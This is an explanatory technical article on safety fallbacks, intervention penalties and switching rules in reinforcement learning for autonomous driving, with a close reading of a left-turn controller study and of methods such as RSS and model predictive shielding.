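# Safety fallback rewards and switching logic in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

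## What a safety fallback is and how a driving policy is trained

A safety fallback in automated driving is a controller, usually simple and rule-based, that takes over the car when the main controller's next action looks unsafe. The usual fallback is an emergency brake. The main controller is a policy, which is a learned function, typically a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action such as throttle, brake or a lane change. The switching logic is the rule that determines at each moment which of the two controls the car. An intervention occurs when the switching logic overrides the policy.

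Engineers pair the two controllers because their weaknesses differ. In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) built such a pair for a left turn across oncoming traffic. They observe that people can read and check a rule-based controller but struggle to write rules that serve safety, comfort and speed together. A neural network can balance these goals, but its decisions are hard to trace. Engineers who train the network with the fallback in place can either penalize every intervention in the training score or ignore interventions, and this choice affects what the policy learns.

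### Reinforcement learning, with a car as the example

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. For example, the policy of a simulated car on a city street might act ten times a second. At each step it receives the state $s$, such as the speed and position of the car and nearby vehicles, and returns an action $a$. The simulator then advances the traffic by a tenth of a second and produces a new state and a reward $r$, a number that rates the step. An episode is one drive, from the start to the destination or a crash. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formal version, a Markov decision process $(S, A, T, r, \gamma)$, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the reward, and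 a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At ten steps per second, an event three seconds away is 30 steps ahead. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, its reward is weighted at about 74% of its full value, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ at about 4%. Training with $\gamma = 0.9$ therefore gives a policy little incentive to react to a crash three seconds away.

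Driving rewards nearly always combine several terms. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts these terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and reports that most of the publications it covers simply add them together. A gain on one term can then offset a loss on another. In an example the review repeats from Knox and colleagues, a fixed obstacle blocks the road and the car loses a little reward for every step it stands still. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Waiting forever then gives a total discounted penalty of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If a crash ends the episode and its penalty is less than 100, the policy with the highest return drives into the obstacle.

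The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy, and the action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the first action is $a$ and later actions follow the policy. The action value equals the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, so a penalty also lowers the values of the states that tend to lead to it. If driving fast towards a queue of traffic often ends badly, the states a few seconds earlier get low values too, and the policy shifts towards actions that avoid them.

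Learning algorithms differ in whether they can learn from driving that the current policy did not produce. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy. It collects a batch of driving with the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, limits how much each update can change the policy, and then discards the batch. Deep Q-network learning (DQN) is off-policy. It estimates $Q(s,a)$ for a short list of actions, such as "keep lane" or "change left", and stores every step so that it can learn from it repeatedly, even after the policy has changed. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is also off-policy, and suits continuous actions such as brake pressure. It trains a separate policy network alongside the action values and adds a bonus for randomness, so that the car keeps trying alternatives. The difference matters when there is a fallback, because on an overridden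 step the car executes an action that the policy did not choose.

### Emergency braking and the standard vocabulary

Automatic emergency braking, a familiar feature of ordinary cars, applies the brakes when a crash is near. Sensors, commonly radar or a camera, measure the gap to an object ahead and the speed at which it is closing. A common measure of the danger is time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. For example, a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second leaves two seconds.

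SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, provides the reference vocabulary for automated cars and is the source of the "levels" of driving automation from 0 to 5. J3016 classes emergency braking as an active safety system and excludes it from the levels because it provides only "momentary intervention during potentially hazardous situations", not sustained driving. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, so avoiding crashes is part of its job.

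J3016 also defines "fallback", more narrowly than reinforcement learning researchers use the word. In the standard, a fallback is the response when the system fails or the car leaves its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions the system was designed for. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition. At Level 3 the system may hand this task to a human who is standing by, but at Levels 4 and 5 it must be able to perform it alone. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

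The fallback behind a learned policy has a different trigger: the policy proposes a bad action. This can happen even when every sensor is working and the car is where its designers meant it to drive. The fallback also often runs for much less time. The brake may act for a second or two before the policy resumes driving.

J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The standard allows a stop in the current lane to count. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this is too loose, because a system that can only stop in its lane would meet the definition just because it can do no better. In the post's example, a car hits a deer, loses critical sensors, and can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best that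 system can do, but a working system should be expected to stop on the shoulder. The same concern applies to simple fallbacks such as an emergency brake, which can prevent a crash with what is ahead but leave the car standing in live traffic.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one predates learned driving and came from factory and defence computing. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe plants that refused useful software changes because an earlier change had stopped production. Their remedy, the Simplex architecture, lets new software run while a trusted safety controller stands by. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while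 it ran and insert any bugs, and Sha and colleagues state that these changes could improve control but never degrade it.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified sorting program can safely do the work if a small checker confirms that its output is in order and a slow, verified program takes over when the output is wrong or late. A control command often can't be checked for correctness in this way, but an engineer can check whether the system would still be recoverable after executing it. Sha's rule rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others without requiring proof that they are correct. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller is meant to keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the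 older control laws of the 747, can stabilise.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) contains the rule as a formula:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state lies in the safe set } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command that the main controller requests, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's command and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the one that reaches the machine. For a car, the safe set must exclude collisions and also states in which a collision has become unavoidable. For example, a car heading towards a wall one metre away at 50 km/h has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time.

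*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that the main controller may be a human pilot or a neural network, so a learned policy fits the scheme unchanged. The classic design requires engineers to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that requirement with checks at run time, which permits backups that are hard to verify. With either design, the guarantee covers only the hazards in the safety specification. For example, a brake that reliably stops short of the car ahead does not protect against a lorry following too closely.

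### Where the penalty enters the loop

With these parts in place, one step of training runs as follows.

1. The policy reads the state and proposes an action.
2. The switching logic checks what would follow and accepts or rejects the proposal.
3. The car executes one action, either the policy's or the fallback's.
4. The simulator produces the next state, and the training program computes the reward.
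5. The learning algorithm records the step and, from time to time, updates the policy.

The check in the second step is usually cautious. Krasowski and colleagues define a safety function that equals 1 only for actions verified as safe. It may reject a harmless action, but it must never accept a dangerous one. Some interventions will therefore be unnecessary, and a reward that penalizes interventions will penalize those too. Some safety filters respond to an unsafe action by handing control to an emergency brake. Others replace it with the nearest safe action or let the policy choose only among safe ones.

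The charge belongs to the fourth step. In the design by Aksjonov and Kyrki, the switching logic sends an extra signal to the reward calculation that shows whether the fallback acted. This signal is not part of the state that the policy observes. Let $I_t$ be 1 when the switching logic overrides the policy and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the size of the charge. The reward becomes

$$r_t = r_{\text{progress}} + r_{\text{comfort}} + r_{\text{rules}} + r_{\text{collision}} - p\,I_t$$

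The last term, the intervention penalty, is used only while the policy is learning. Once training ends, the designer can turn off the learning algorithm and the reward, but the switching logic stays in the car.

### One scene, four arrangements

Suppose the car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and a delivery van stands in its lane 40 metres ahead. The fallback brakes at 7 m/s², which stops the car in 14 metres. The switching logic accepts an action only if the gap one step later would still exceed the stopping distance by at least 2 metres. If the policy holds its speed, the logic first rejects an action after 1.7 seconds, with 16.2 metres left. The car then brakes for two seconds and stops 2.2 metres short of the van.

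A collision penalty is a negative reward for an actual crash. In this scene the fallback prevents the crash, so the penalty stays at zero and the policy doesn't learn from it that it nearly crashed. The penalty is coarse even without a fallback. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that in its simplest form it is a fixed number, the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

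An intervention penalty applies when the switching logic overrides the policy, whether or not anything is hit. If the penalty $p$ is 10 and the designer applies it once per intervention, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ it already lowers the return by about 8.4 when the van is 40 metres away. The policy can avoid the penalty by decelerating at only about 2.6 m/s² from that distance.

A penalty for hard braking is a comfort term that depends on how sharply the car decelerates, and it can apply when the policy does the braking itself. If the limit is 4 m/s², a policy that waits until the van is 20 metres away must brake at about 5.5 m/s² to stop in the same place. It is penalised even though it doesn't need the fallback. Two of the publications in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues penalise hard braking, and the reviewers warn that such a term can conflict with safety, since a hard stop is sometimes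 the right action.

| What happens | Collision penalty | Intervention penalty | Hard-braking penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy slows from 40 m at 2.6 m/s² | no | no | no |
| The policy brakes from 20 m at 5.5 m/s² | no | no | yes |
| The policy holds its speed and the fallback stops the car | no | yes | yes, if the term uses the car's actual motion |
| The policy holds its speed, there is no fallback, and the car hits the van | yes | no | no |

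The fourth arrangement is a safety filter that still brakes the car to a stop but leaves the reward unchanged. If the reward consists of a term for distance covered and a collision penalty, stopping late doesn't reduce the policy's reward. With discounting, it even scores slightly higher than slowing early, because the car covers the same distance sooner. A hard-braking term based on the car's actual motion would have the opposite effect, because it would indirectly penalise the fallback's stop. Without such a term, the policy has no reason to learn to brake for the van and may come to depend on the fallback.

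## A left-turn controller trained with and without a penalty for emergency braking

The left-turn system of Aksjonov and Kyrki combines a neural network as the policy, an emergency brake as the fallback, a written switching rule and a fixed intervention penalty. They also trained a second network without the penalty, which directly tests the effect of that one reward term, though on a very small scale. The paper appeared in January 2022, and a journal version, *A Safety-Critical Decision-Making and Control Framework*, followed in June 2023. The journal version's abstract describes the same manoeuvre and conclusions and mentions no new experiment.

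### The scene and the controllers

In an unprotected left turn, no signal stops the oncoming traffic. The automated car approaches from the south and turns left across the path of a single car driving straight from the north, which has priority. The simulator's autopilot drives the oncoming car with yielding switched off, so it won't slow down to avoid a crash. The two cars do not communicate.

Aksjonov and Kyrki want the car to pass in front of the oncoming car when there is time ("cutting"), and otherwise to adjust its speed so that it passes behind, preferably without stopping ("yielding"). A single network has to learn both behaviours and choose between them. They don't want the car to wait at the entrance until the road is empty, or to drive in and stop in the middle, because both solutions would be safe but slow.

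The experiments ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The network has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Its six inputs are the two position coordinates and the speed of each car, and its output is a throttle setting between 0 and 1. A separate controller steers the car along a planned route of waypoints.

The fallback is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller that operates the brake pedal. PID control is a standard engineering method that corrects an error $e_t$, here the difference between the desired deceleration and the actual one:

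$$u_t = k_p e_t + k_i \int e_t\,dt + k_d \frac{de_t}{dt}$$

The output $u_t$ is the pedal position, from 0 (released) to 1 (fully pressed). The three parts respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. For the brake, the gains $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$ are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. This controller has no learned parameters, and an engineer can check it by hand.

The network cannot apply the brake. It can only ease off the throttle and let friction slow the car, so all braking in the results comes from the fallback. This makes interventions easy to see in the recorded drives, but a penalty on interventions also penalizes any use of the brake.

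Aksjonov and Kyrki trained the network with PPO for 1.2 million time steps, using a discount factor of 0.99. The simulation runs at 50 steps per second, so if the network acts at every step, the training amounts to about 6 hours and 40 minutes of driving. At this rate, the discount factor strongly favors near-term rewards, because a reward three seconds away is 150 steps ahead and keeps only about 22% of its weight.

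### Time to reach and the stopping distance

The switching rule begins with the conflict point, the place where the planned paths of the two cars cross. The software takes it from a high-definition map. For each car, the rule computes the time to reach (TTR) this point:

$$TTR = \frac{d_c}{v}$$

Here $d_c$ is the distance to the conflict point and $v$ is the car's current speed. The software calculates $d_c$ by adding up the distances between successive waypoints, so it follows the curve of the turn. Time to reach suits crossing paths better than time-to-collision does, because each car has its own distance to a shared point and the danger is that both cars arrive there at the same time.

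Suppose both cars travel at 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres per second, and the automated car is 20 metres from the conflict point. It will reach that point in 2.9 seconds. If the oncoming car is 60 metres from that point, it needs 8.6 seconds, so the automated car would arrive 5.8 seconds earlier. If the oncoming car is 30 metres from it, it needs 4.3 seconds and the lead shrinks to 1.4 seconds. The rule compares this lead with a threshold to decide whether the automated car has time to go first.

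Aksjonov and Kyrki give no value for the threshold. Kikot (2023) gives one for a similar rule in *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making*, which lets a car ignore another vehicle if it would reach the collision point at least 2 seconds earlier. In a test with a left turn through dense oncoming traffic, this rule improved the car's performance by 30 cases out of 260. Kikot calls the rule controversial and warns that using it indiscriminately may lead to dangerous driving.

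The threshold has to allow for several simplifications. The time-to-reach calculation assumes that both cars keep their current speed, and it treats each car as a point, although a car 4.5 metres long takes about 0.65 seconds to pass a given spot at 25 km/h. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), a study of when drivers accept a gap in traffic, uses a conflict zone instead. The yielding car must clear the whole zone before the next oncoming vehicle arrives, and the safety margin is the time between the two events.

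If there is no time to go first, the rule checks whether the car can still stop. The distance it needs is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_i^2}{2a}$$

where $v_i$ is the current speed, $v_f$ is the final speed (zero for a full stop) and $a$ is the acceleration, which must be negative for braking. At 25 km/h with braking at 5 m/s², this gives $(0 - 6.94^2)/(2 \times -5)$, or about 4.8 metres. The car should come to rest one waypoint before the conflict point, so with waypoints 2 metres apart the fallback would have to start braking about 6.8 metres before it.

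Slowing down helps the policy avoid an intervention in two ways, since the car arrives later and the stopping distance falls with the square of the speed:

| Speed | Time to reach a point 10 m ahead | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 1.4 s | 4.8 m |
| 15 km/h | 2.4 s | 1.7 m |
| 10 km/h | 3.6 s | 0.8 m |
| 5 km/h | 7.2 s | 0.2 m |

A car rolling towards the conflict point at 10 km/h can therefore get within a few metres of it before the brake acts, even while the other car is still crossing.

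### An error in the printed rule

The paper states the braking condition backwards. Both the text and Algorithm 1 apply the brake when $d_{\text{safe}}$ is smaller than $d_c$. Taken literally, this rule would brake a car that is 20 metres away and needs only 4.8 metres to stop, but would leave the network in control of a car 3 metres away. This contradicts the stated purpose of $d_{\text{safe}}$, which is to mark the last point where braking can begin.

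The comparison of arrival times in Algorithm 1 looks reversed too. The listing moves on to the braking check only if the oncoming car would arrive later than the automated car by more than the threshold, which is exactly the case in which the automated car has time to go first. A rule that matches the explanation in the text is

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{safe}} & \text{if } TTR_{\text{oncoming}} - TTR_{\text{own}} \le \text{threshold and } d_c \le d_{\text{safe}} \\ a_t^{\text{learn}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

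where $a_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the brake command and $a_t^{\text{learn}}$ is the network's throttle command. The waypoint margin would be added to $d_{\text{safe}}$.

The recorded drives support this reading. In the cutting run, the oncoming car arrived late, so the printed rule would have braked the automated car as it approached, but the brake stayed off. In the yielding run of the network trained without the penalty, the brake came on, although the printed rule would have left the network in control. The mistake is therefore probably in the write-up, not in the software that produced the results. Copying Algorithm 1 as printed would produce a different and dangerous controller.

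### The five reward terms

The reward at each step is a plain sum:

$$r_t = R_{\text{ADAS}} + R_{\text{lka}} + R_v + R_{a,\text{lon}} + R_{a,\text{lat}}$$

The abbreviation ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance system, here the emergency brake. Its term is the intervention penalty:

$$R_{\text{ADAS}} = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } a_t = a_t^{\text{safe}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

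The penalty applies at every time step in which the car executes the safe action, so a longer intervention receives a larger total penalty. A stop from 25 km/h at 5 m/s² lasts 1.4 seconds, or about 69 steps. The penalties for that stop total about 1,700, or about 1,250 when discounted to the moment braking begins. The training software rescales the rewards before the network learns from them, so the penalty's size matters only relative to the other four reward terms.

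The lane-keeping term $R_{\text{lka}}$ allows the centre of the car to stray up to 1.5 metres to either side of the planned path. The network does not steer, but its throttle setting affects how well the steering controller follows the path.

The speed term $R_v$ is highest at the limit of 25 km/h, falls as the car slows, and becomes a penalty below 5 km/h. It allows slight speeding, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It describes an allowance of 5 km/h above the limit but starts the penalty at 35 km/h.

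The last two terms are meant to keep the ride comfortable by limiting longitudinal acceleration, including braking, to 5 m/s² and lateral acceleration to 3 m/s². The lateral limit conflicts with the speed term in a tight turn. At 25 km/h, any curve with a radius below about 16 metres produces more than 3 m/s², so the car has to drive slower.

The training record shows this conflict. Early on, the network's actions favored speed, and its lateral-acceleration reward dropped sharply. Aksjonov and Kyrki place this phase in the first 220,000 "ms", which probably means time steps. The network later reached a compromise between the two terms, but the total reward still fell noticeably whenever a new action triggered the brake.

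### Cutting and yielding with the penalty in place

Aksjonov and Kyrki show three drives by the network trained with the full reward, and the brake did not act in any of them.

In the cutting run, the oncoming car reached the intersection late and the automated car turned in front of it. The oncoming car kept roughly the same speed throughout, which suggests that the turn did not obstruct it. The throttle signal was smooth. Longitudinal acceleration stayed within its limit, but lateral acceleration was a weak point, and Aksjonov and Kyrki suggest that longer training might improve it.

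The car also drove well below the 25 km/h limit, even though it had time to go first. Aksjonov and Kyrki say the network gave up speed to satisfy the intervention penalty and the two comfort terms on acceleration. They show no run without the penalty in which the car goes first, so it is unclear how much of the lost speed was due to the penalty and how much to the comfort terms.

In both yielding runs, the automated car did not have enough time to go first. In one, it slowed, let the oncoming car pass and completed the turn without stopping. In the other, the oncoming car arrived later, and the automated car had to slow further and stop very briefly before accelerating again. Both accelerations stayed within their limits. The network used only the throttle throughout.

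These drives show that one network can learn both behaviours and time its approach well enough to avoid emergency braking. However, they are three selected examples, and the paper reports no success rate over many arrival times. A success rate would be most informative for borderline cases, where the lead is close to the threshold and a small change in the other car's speed reverses the right decision.

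### The network trained without the penalty

For the ablation, Aksjonov and Kyrki trained another network without $R_{\text{ADAS}}$, using only the other four reward terms. They tested it on yielding, because a car that has time to cut in front may never trigger the emergency brake under either reward.

This network also learned a smooth throttle policy, and Aksjonov and Kyrki judge that it met every requirement except the main one, safety. Its approach while yielding triggered the emergency brake. The fallback took control and fully stopped the car, so there was no crash. Aksjonov and Kyrki report that the stop significantly reduced comfort and cost efficiency, since braking turns kinetic energy into heat and wears the brakes, which releases particles.

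The network trained with the penalty slowed gradually by easing off the throttle, whereas the other kept going until the fallback had to brake. A full stop alone does not distinguish the two networks, because the one trained with the penalty also stopped briefly in one of its yielding runs.

The result is what one would expect if the penalty works, but the evidence is weak. Aksjonov and Kyrki compare one network per reward, and PPO starts from random weights and explores at random, so even two networks trained on the same reward can behave differently. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the penalty or chance caused the difference. They report no such repeats, no counts of collisions or interventions over many drives, and no penalty size other than 25. They present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the scene, with a single other car, is relatively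 simple.

The emergency-braking fallback was active for both networks during training and testing. The comparison therefore concerns the effect of the penalty. Measuring how much each network depended on the brake would require a test with the brake disconnected, which nobody ran. In such a test, the network trained without the penalty would probably have hit the oncoming car, since its approach was unsafe under the switching rule. The network trained with the penalty might have completed its three drives unaided, because the brake never activated in them, but those drives don't show how it would behave in other situations.

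### Why the speed and acceleration terms were not enough

Even without the penalty, the reward contained terms that emergency braking should affect. A stopped car loses speed reward, and a hard stop can exceed the comfort limit. Aksjonov and Kyrki do not analyse why these terms did not discourage the braking, but their design may explain it.

The acceleration term probably penalised emergency braking very little. The fallback's PID controller aims for a maximum desired deceleration. If that target is the same 5 m/s² that the comfort term allows, a well-controlled emergency stop stays at the edge of the permitted range and incurs almost no penalty. Passengers would still find such a stop much less pleasant than coasting, which fits the loss of comfort in the recorded drive.

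The speed term doesn't distinguish well between slowing early and stopping late. Return to the car that is 20 metres from the conflict point at 25 km/h, with the oncoming car 30 metres away. The oncoming car will have cleared the point after about five seconds. The automated car has two ways to yield:

- It can slow steadily by about 1.2 m/s² and reach the conflict point after five seconds, still rolling at about 4 km/h.
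- It can hold its speed for 2.2 seconds until the fallback brakes, stop after 3.6 seconds, and stand still for the remaining 1.4 seconds.

(For simplicity, the example leaves out the margin of one waypoint.) Both cars cover 20 metres in five seconds, so if the speed reward were proportional to speed, its undiscounted total would be equal for both. As with the delivery van, discounting would then favour the car that brakes late, which would earn about 12% more over the five seconds.

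The penalty for driving below 5 km/h instead favors slowing down early, since a car that brakes late stands still for longer and needs more time to regain speed. But these disadvantages begin more than three and a half seconds after the decision to keep going, when a reward counts for only about 17% of its full value. Together, the four terms therefore give the network a weak and partly contradictory reason to slow down early.

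Learning is also harder once the emergency brake takes over. The network's throttle command no longer reaches the car, so changing it cannot improve the reward during the stop. Only changing the commands in the seconds before the brake takes over can help, and the network has to learn this from small differences in later rewards.

The intervention penalty makes the difference between slowing early and holding speed large. In the example, slowing early incurs no penalty, while holding speed leads to about 69 consecutive penalties of 25. The penalty starts as soon as the fallback acts and does not depend on how hard the fallback brakes or how long the car then stands still. It therefore penalizes a bad approach even when the resulting stop is within the comfort limits.

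The resulting driving was gentle partly because the policy had no control over the brake. A policy that controls only the throttle has to slow early to avoid the penalty. A policy with its own brake could avoid the same penalty by braking at nearly 5 m/s² just before the switching rule would have activated the fallback, and the passengers would feel almost the same stop.

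## Rules that decide when the fallback takes over and gives control back

Switching rules differ mainly in what triggers them. The left-turn rule of Aksjonov and Kyrki compares arrival times and stopping distances with fixed thresholds. Other rules simulate the worst that nearby traffic could do, test whether a backup controller could still rescue the car, or estimate how risky or unfamiliar the situation is. Any rule can raise a false alarm by intervening when the action would have been harmless, or miss a dangerous action. Intervening earlier usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

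### Thresholds on time and distance

The simplest trigger is a limit on time-to-collision, such as braking when less than two seconds remain. This measure assumes that the current closing speed will not change. If a car follows 5 metres behind another and both drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the closing speed is zero and the trigger does not activate, even though hard braking by the car in front would cause a crash.

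Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a distance rule that covers this case. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the company Mobileye and expresses the legal duty of care as formulas. For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

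$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\max}$, while the rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is 3 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 5 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². The rear car could cover 10.4 metres while responding and 46.2 metres while braking, and the front car would cover 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 31.6 metres. It depends heavily on the assumptions:

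| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 49.4 m |
| Front car assumed to brake at no more than 6 m/s² | 23.3 m |
| Front car standing still | 56.6 m |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum, and the rear car must then follow a "proper response". It may do anything within the acceleration limit during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the danger has passed. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the danger has passed. A switching rule built on RSS would therefore not need to override a policy that already brakes hard enough.

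RSS acts much earlier than a time-to-collision limit. In the example, suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² when the gap is 31.6 metres. If the following car holds its speed, time-to-collision drops to two seconds only after 1.45 seconds. The following car then needs 40 metres to stop at 5 m/s² but has only about 27.6 metres, including the distance the front car will still cover. Under RSS, it starts braking after half a second and stops 6.6 metres behind the front car.

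Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. If $b_{\max}$ is set too low, the fallback can therefore take over too late to prevent a crash. With the 23.3-metre gap from the table, a front car that brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6 leaves the rear car 48.3 metres to stop, but the rear car needs 50 even if it doesn't accelerate first. A very high value causes unnecessary takeovers, because the car must then treat all traffic ahead as if it were standing still. The proof also doesn't cover crashes that others cause, which a car surrounded by motorway traffic cannot rule out by any action.

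RSS sets separate safe distances along the lane and across it, and treats a situation as dangerous only when both gaps are shorter than their safe distances (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, 2026). This avoids false alarms when a car drives close beside another in the next lane with a large enough sideways gap. But the safe distances can still cause false alarms. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes them as intentionally conservative and points out that a car may still be able to steer around an obstacle when braking alone can no longer prevent a crash.

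A distance rule also needs a good prediction of how the car itself will move. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead at a set distance. The rule required a gap of at least 3 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, which comes to 33 metres at 20 m/s. The filters replaced an unacceptable command with the nearest acceptable one. The simulations varied the car's weight, the slope of the road and how strongly the car responded to commands.

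A filter that relied on a single prediction model kept the required gap for the whole drive in 74.4% of 2,400 drives. The filter that Zhou and colleagues propose uses several models and adds a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. It kept the gap in 94.3% of drives and intervened less often, in 6.63% of steps compared with 8.11% for the single-model filter. A stricter filter that had to satisfy eight models at once kept the gap in 99.0% of drives. None of the filters allowed a collision, so the failures were all cases of following too closely. The simulator gave the filters exact positions and speeds, which a real car would have to estimate.

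### Worst-case verification at an intersection

At an intersection, a car can avoid a collision by stopping before the crossing traffic or by getting out of its way. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, use both options in their check. They call a state $s$ "proactively safe" if

$$\text{PSS}(s) = \Big(\bigwedge_{l_i} d_{\text{FS}} > SG_d\Big) \vee \Big(\bigwedge_{l_i} t_{\text{HW}} > SG_t\Big)$$

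The symbol $\wedge$ means that the condition must hold for every lane $l_i$, and $\vee$ means "or". The variable $d_{\text{FS}}$ is the distance that would remain between the car and the conflict zone after an emergency stop. The time $t_{\text{HW}}$ is the margin between the car leaving the intersection and another vehicle arriving. Kamran and colleagues set both safety gaps to 0.5, presumably in metres for $SG_d$ and seconds for $SG_t$.

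The check of a proposed action has three steps:

1. The software simulates the action until the next decision, 0.3 seconds later.
2. Over the same period, it moves all other vehicles according to worst-case assumptions.
3. It accepts the action if the resulting state is proactively safe, and otherwise executes an emergency manoeuvre.

For the worst case, the software assumes that a vehicle on a crossing lane accelerates to the maximum speed and that a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane brakes to a stop. The measured position and speed of both vehicles may be off by three standard deviations of the sensor error. If a building or parked van blocks the view, the software also assumes that a hidden vehicle is approaching at maximum speed from just beyond the visible part of the road.

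If emergency braking averages 4 m/s², an action that would leave the car 9 metres before the conflict zone at 8 m/s passes, because the car could stop within 8 metres. If the policy then proposes to hold that speed, the car would be 6.6 metres from the zone at the next decision, too close to stop. It would have to travel those 6.6 metres and, say, another 10 metres to clear the zone, which takes about 2.1 seconds. If the nearest vehicle needs at least 3 seconds to arrive, the margin is 0.9 seconds and the action passes. But if the view ends 30 metres from the zone, a hidden vehicle travelling at the maximum speed of 14 m/s could arrive after 2.14 seconds. The margin is then only 0.07 seconds, so the fallback takes over. It can still stop the car, because the previous action passed the same check.

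The rule triggers the fallback at the last moment when a stop or exit is certain to work, which depends on how forceful the emergency manoeuvre is allowed to be. Kamran and colleagues varied the limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A rule-based policy using the check crossed faster but less comfortably with a higher limit, and had to drive more cautiously with a lower one.

Kamran and colleagues report no collisions in training or in 30 test scenarios with different levels of sensor noise and driver cooperation. The simulator limited sensor errors to three standard deviations, the same limit the check assumes, so larger errors remain untested. The check could also miss an unsafe action if a vehicle exceeded the assumed maximum speed. False alarms should be common, since most drivers don't accelerate towards a car in their path and most blind corners have nobody behind them.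 Kamran and colleagues penalised the policy for every rejected action, including those rejected because of false alarms.

### Model predictive shielding

The stop-or-exit check is specific to intersections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a general version that works with any backup controller. It follows the Simplex rule and counts a state as safe if the backup can recover from it. At each step, the software predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to, then simulates the backup from there. The backup can recover if, within a fixed number of steps and without passing through an unsafe state, it reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. For a car, the backup could brake fully and then remain stationary. The policy acts only when the predicted state is recoverable. Otherwise the backup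 acts, and the previous check has already confirmed that it can recover from the current state. A car that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in one. The method doesn't require calculating all safe states in advance, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of vehicles and obstacles grows.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that must move sideways while balancing a pole. He trained the policy on runs of 200 steps, and at that length it was perfectly safe even without the shield. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy's probability of being in a safe state fell to nearly zero, while the shielded policy's stayed at 100%. The shield reduced the distance travelled in the shorter runs. With a simpler backup that could only keep the pole balanced near a resting position, the cart was also safe but hardly moved. A weak backup can therefore cause many unnecessary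 interventions.

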